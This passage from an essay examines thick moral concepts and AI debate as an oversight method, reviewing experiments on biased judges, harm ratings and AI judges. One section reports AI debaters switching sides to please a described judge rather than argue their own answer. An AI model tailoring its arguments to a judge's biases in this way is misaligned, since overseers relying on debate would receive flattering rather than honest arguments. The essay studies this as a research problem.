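Scientists who study well-being also have to choose what to measure. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova called an empirical hypothesis *mixed* if it concerns a cause or a correlation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it with ordinary statistics, but they first have to decide what counts as a life going well.

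Suppose a woman moves to a distant suburb. She is bored and tense on the train every day, but she rates her satisfaction with her life higher than before because she loves her new house. The move may have reduced her well-being if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, but it increased her well-being if that consists of satisfaction with one's life. More data about her would not show which definition to use.

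Putnam made a similar point about terms in welfare economics, but Alexandrova was more concerned with what scientists should do about it. She wanted them to keep making mixed claims, since research that avoided every value judgment would no longer be about the well-being that people care about. But she worried that they might impose their own values on other people, or fail to notice that they had made a value judgment. She proposed that scientists make their value presuppositions explicit, check whether any are controversial, and consult the people the research affects.

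A common alternative is to replace the thick concept with a technical one. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), which draws on work by Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, discusses this strategy in research on intelligence. The paper treats *intelligence* as a thick concept, because calling people intelligent both describes their abilities and praises them. Psychologists disagree about which abilities it includes, so some prefer to study *g*, a statistical factor that Charles Spearman introduced to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

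Unlike one of Millgram's starred words, *g* comes with a way to measure it. But Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that measuring *g* still involves value judgments. The measurement doesn't settle how to divide up narrower abilities, such as memory, and *g* may vary with the tests researchers choose. People also want to use the results to decide who needs extra help at school or who might have dementia, and these purposes influence which abilities seem worth testing. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the same is true of AI benchmarks, so designers should document the values behind their choice of tasks.

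In a debate, Alice could follow this advice by stating her definition of well-being as a subclaim instead of leaving it implicit. The judge would then know that she can accept the commuting data without accepting the conclusion, and Bob could challenge the definition directly. This works only if somebody notices the presupposition. Consulting commuters might reveal one that both debaters had missed, and might lead to a definition that most people accept, though those people could still be mistaken about what makes their lives go well.

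## What experiments with AI models and AI debates show

A biased judge may assess Alice's definition of well-being badly even when it is stated openly. Irving and colleagues saw this problem when they proposed AI debate in 2018, and they asked for experiments on whether debate helps biased human judges with moral questions, perhaps questions about fairness. They also conceded that someone could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may cling to a mistaken moral feeling whatever the debaters say.

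Researchers have since tested debate with biased human judges, who decided factual questions, and in separate experiments had an AI system judge debates on moral questions. None of these experiments asked people to decide after a debate whether something was fair.

### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. These judges assessed 121 claims, such as "homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols". They first gave their own answer. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. Researchers call this second format consultancy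 and often compare debate with it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points each. It beat the single adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptical ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The advantage was larger among mainstream judges because the single adviser misled them. Those who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5 percent of the time when the adviser argued against it.

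This suggests that debate can still be useful when judges have strong prior beliefs, as when the judge of a debate about a prison dislikes prisoners. But Rahman and colleagues could measure accuracy only because experts had already checked every claim against scientific papers. The experiment therefore tested biased judges but not thick terms such as "reckless", because no study could show a judge that a decision was reckless in the way that a study of masks can show a sceptic that she is wrong about masks.

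The same is true of a larger experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while reading a single adviser did not improve it. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may be due to chance.

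Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges, which designers might want to use for evaluative leaves. A weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

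### Debaters who argue against their own answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used subjective questions to test debate's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most of the questions described a situation and two possible actions, and others asked for opinions on contentious issues, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question several times, in different words, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then used the 145 questions that every model had answered consistently.

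The four models debated one another, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could measure which debater won but not whether the judge was right. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own answer. But when another AI model compared individual arguments without being told which ones supported the debater's own answer, it tended to rate the arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant.

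The 2025 paper treats the first result as support for the assumption about lying. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters, so their own answers could win without better arguments. AI models learn from similar text, so the judge and the debaters may often have favored the same answers. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85 percent of debates, whichever models were arguing, and the paper suggests that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

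In another part of the experiment, the models could choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The description always conflicted with the model's own answer. For example, a model whose answer put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched sides to suit the judge, but rarely switched without a description. This is a serious problem for evaluative leaves, because if both debaters expect the judge to think that prisoners deserve whatever happens to them, neither may argue that the prison is cruel.

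The experiment had no human judges, so it cannot show whether people would be as hard to persuade. It also mostly concerned what someone should do, which is a thin question, rather than whether a word such as *cruel* applies.

### What people count as harmful

*Harmful* is closer to a thick term, because it describes an effect and counts against whatever causes it. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI system would be. The scale ran from 0, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example, to 100, with a request for help trafficking children. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the scale, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

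To explain the ratings, the researchers used AI systems to label each request with the harmful actions, harmful effects and human values it involved. These labels accounted for 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Requests involving self-harm, crime or harm to children received higher ratings, while those labeled with psychological or social harm received lower ones. The raters' characteristics accounted for only 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of them. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

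These results do not establish that *harmful* depends mainly on the facts about a request and hardly at all on the values of the person judging it. The labels were not purely factual, since they included "Duty to Promote Public Welfare" and a right to privacy. Age, education and a few questionnaires are also only a rough guide to what someone values. AI safety models predicted the ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual raters, which suggests that people differ in systematic ways that are lost in the average.

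The results do not support shapelessness either. The labels left most of the variation unexplained, but a better list of facts might explain more, and some of the variation probably comes from careless or inconsistent rating.

### One overall judgment or several smaller ones

An older experiment comes closest to testing a breakdown into purely factual subclaims. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants saw a picture or a comment and only said which features it had. The researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the picture or comment broke it. Each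 rule had 2,000 examples, and 20 people in each group judged each example.

The checklist produced more violations under all four rules. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference persisted when the researchers told the checklist users the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school.

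How the ticks are combined may be part of the reason, because one mistaken tick is enough to produce a violation. It cannot be the whole reason, because for 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to say the feature was present when they knew about the rule. They may have needed a dog to be bigger before they called it "large" if the label meant the dog was not allowed. Knobe's experiments on *intentionally* suggest something similar.

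Balagopalan and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that normative judgment "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". The two methods gave different answers, but the rules defined a violation entirely by its features, so the people who judged violations directly may have been too lenient. Words such as *large* and *short* also left them room to be lenient, and a limit in kilograms would have left much less. The experiment still shows that a judge's answer to a factual subclaim can depend on whether she knows what it will be used for. This is another reason to use separate judges for the facts, though they may reach harsher verdicts.

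In a study of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, splitting the question seems to have helped. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, first asked people for a single overall judgment. Their agreement was only 0.175, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then asked two questions:

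1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through hostility or stereotypes?

A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though the comparison is rough because the researchers used a different statistic. People agreed more about the first question than about the second, which still requires an evaluation. Splitting the question made the disagreement easier to locate, but did not make the whole question factual.

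Hakimi and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by having GPT-5.2 label the same 25,974 comments in both formats. It called 30.2 percent of them hostile when it answered one question and 21.8 percent when it answered two. With one question, it seems to have used a shortcut, flagging comments that mentioned immigration and sounded negative. Its average agreement with people across topics rose from 74 to 79 percent with two questions, though this may be partly because the people had answered the same two questions. In both formats, GPT-5.2 flagged far more comments about border control than people did.

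AI judges that agree on the smaller questions may still disagree on the larger one. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare pairs of chatbot replies, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two replies about a home workout was better. All 19 agreed that one reply was more specific, and every judge with a consistent view agreed that the other was more insightful. Across the full dataset, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons.

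People showed the same pattern in a much smaller test. Seven raters agreed 92.8 percent of the time on attributes but only 57.6 percent of the time on which reply was better. The gap is probably larger than usual because the researchers selected 21 cases on which the AI judges disagreed overall.

The AI judges weighed the attributes differently. One gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. In a debate, this would be a disagreement about the aggregation rule, so settling more factual subclaims would not resolve it.

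The judges could also agree on leaves that were evaluative rather than factual, such as *insightful* and *harmful*. When two AI judges chose different winners, they agreed about which reply was more harmful 91.5 percent of the time, but about which was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time. The lower figure for accuracy may be partly because disagreements about accuracy often lead judges to choose different winners. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that factual questions are always easier.

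Judging separate criteria instead of overall quality does not reliably bring AI judges closer to human ones. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared how people and AI models ranked student essays. On one set of essays, when GPT-4o's instructions included examples, its agreement with people was 0.44 for overall quality and 0.47 to 0.55 for separate criteria such as organisation. But Llama 3.1's agreement was 0.58 for overall quality and at most 0.56 for any separate criterion.

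Huynh and colleagues also had to combine the criteria without knowing how much each one mattered. They counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule avoids a value judgment about the weights, but it cannot rank two essays when one has better ideas and the other has better spelling. They found that cautious rules like this tended to lower agreement between people and AI models.

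The clearest success for a value-neutral checklist comes from a task where judging behavior as good or bad was a distraction. In *HumanLLM* (2026), an AI judge assessed how realistically AI systems imitated human psychology. Its overall scores correlated with those of human experts at only 0.43 and 0.61, because it marked characters down for realistic faults. For example, it gave 5 out of 100 to a scene in which a character defensively blamed outsiders, citing a lack of empathy. With neutral questions, such as whether the character blamed external factors for a failure, the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.90. The neutral questions worked because the task was to measure realism. They might have left out something the judge needed if the task had been to decide whether the character was cruel.

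None of these studies makes the comparison that would best test whether a thick term can be broken down into factual subclaims alone. In such a test, AI systems would debate claims such as "this prison is cruel" before three groups of human judges. The first group would judge only factual subclaims, and a factual rule would combine their answers. The second would also judge evaluative subclaims, and the third would judge the whole claim at once. Researchers could then compare how often the judges in each group agreed and how easily a dishonest debater misled them. They could also measure accuracy by starting with prisons that almost everyone considers cruel or humane, although success on these would not guarantee success on disputed ones.

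### A language model as McDowell's outsider

Language models might also provide a direct test of McDowell's argument that an outsider could not learn where a word such as *cruel* applies. A language model has never suffered cruelty, and many people doubt that it condemns anything. If it still applies *cruel* to new cases as people do, it seems to be an outsider that has learned the word, and it may have found the descriptive pattern that philosophers could not state.

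Earlier approaches to machine ethics could not have tested this. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that anyone who defines a thick concept for a computer has to assume that its evaluative and descriptive parts can be separated. A language model needs no definition because it learns the word from examples of its use. Its success would therefore be evidence about the concept, not just a result of the programmer's assumption.

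It is harder than it looks to establish whether models apply such words the way people do. ETHICS, a benchmark from 2020, included a task in which models matched words for character traits to short scenes. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable and may have seen its questions during training.

Familiar examples can make a model look more competent than it is. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four models matched people's moral ratings on 30 existing scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words in the scenarios. People thought it was unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats. They also thought it was much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. The models' ratings hardly changed between versions.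 *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could shift when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

These failures may have disappeared in newer models, and none of the experiments tested *cruel* itself. But the experiments show that a good test would need new cases in which a small factual change makes people change their verdict.

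If a current model passed such a test, McDowell's defenders could reply that it was never an outsider, because it learned from an enormous amount of text by people who condemn cruelty, argue about it, excuse it and explain what is bad about it. It may therefore have learned the evaluative point of the word along with its applications. That might be enough to meet Williams's condition for the anthropologist, even if the model feels nothing. A model that passed without feelings would, however, be a counterexample to the stronger view that using a moral concept requires the feelings that go with it.

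A critic could answer that a model is only a mechanism that turns text into verdicts, so if its verdicts are always right, "acts that this model would call cruel" is a non-evaluative description that covers all the cruel acts. But a person's brain is also a mechanism, and nobody would say that "whatever she calls cruel" explains cruelty, even if her judgment were perfect. Describing cruelty by the model's verdicts would not help a debater much either, because the judge would still need her own grasp of cruelty to check them.

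A fairer test would use an invented word, like Gibbard's *gopa*, for a concept that the model could not have learned under another name. Researchers would remove all praise, blame and discussion of values from the rest of the model's training text, then train it on neutral descriptions of acts, each marked as gopa or not gopa. If the model then classified new and difficult cases as the insiders do, that would be evidence against McDowell's second premise. If it failed while a model trained on the insiders' full conversations succeeded, that would support the premise, though a defender of descriptive patterns could still say that the conversations had contained more information about the facts.
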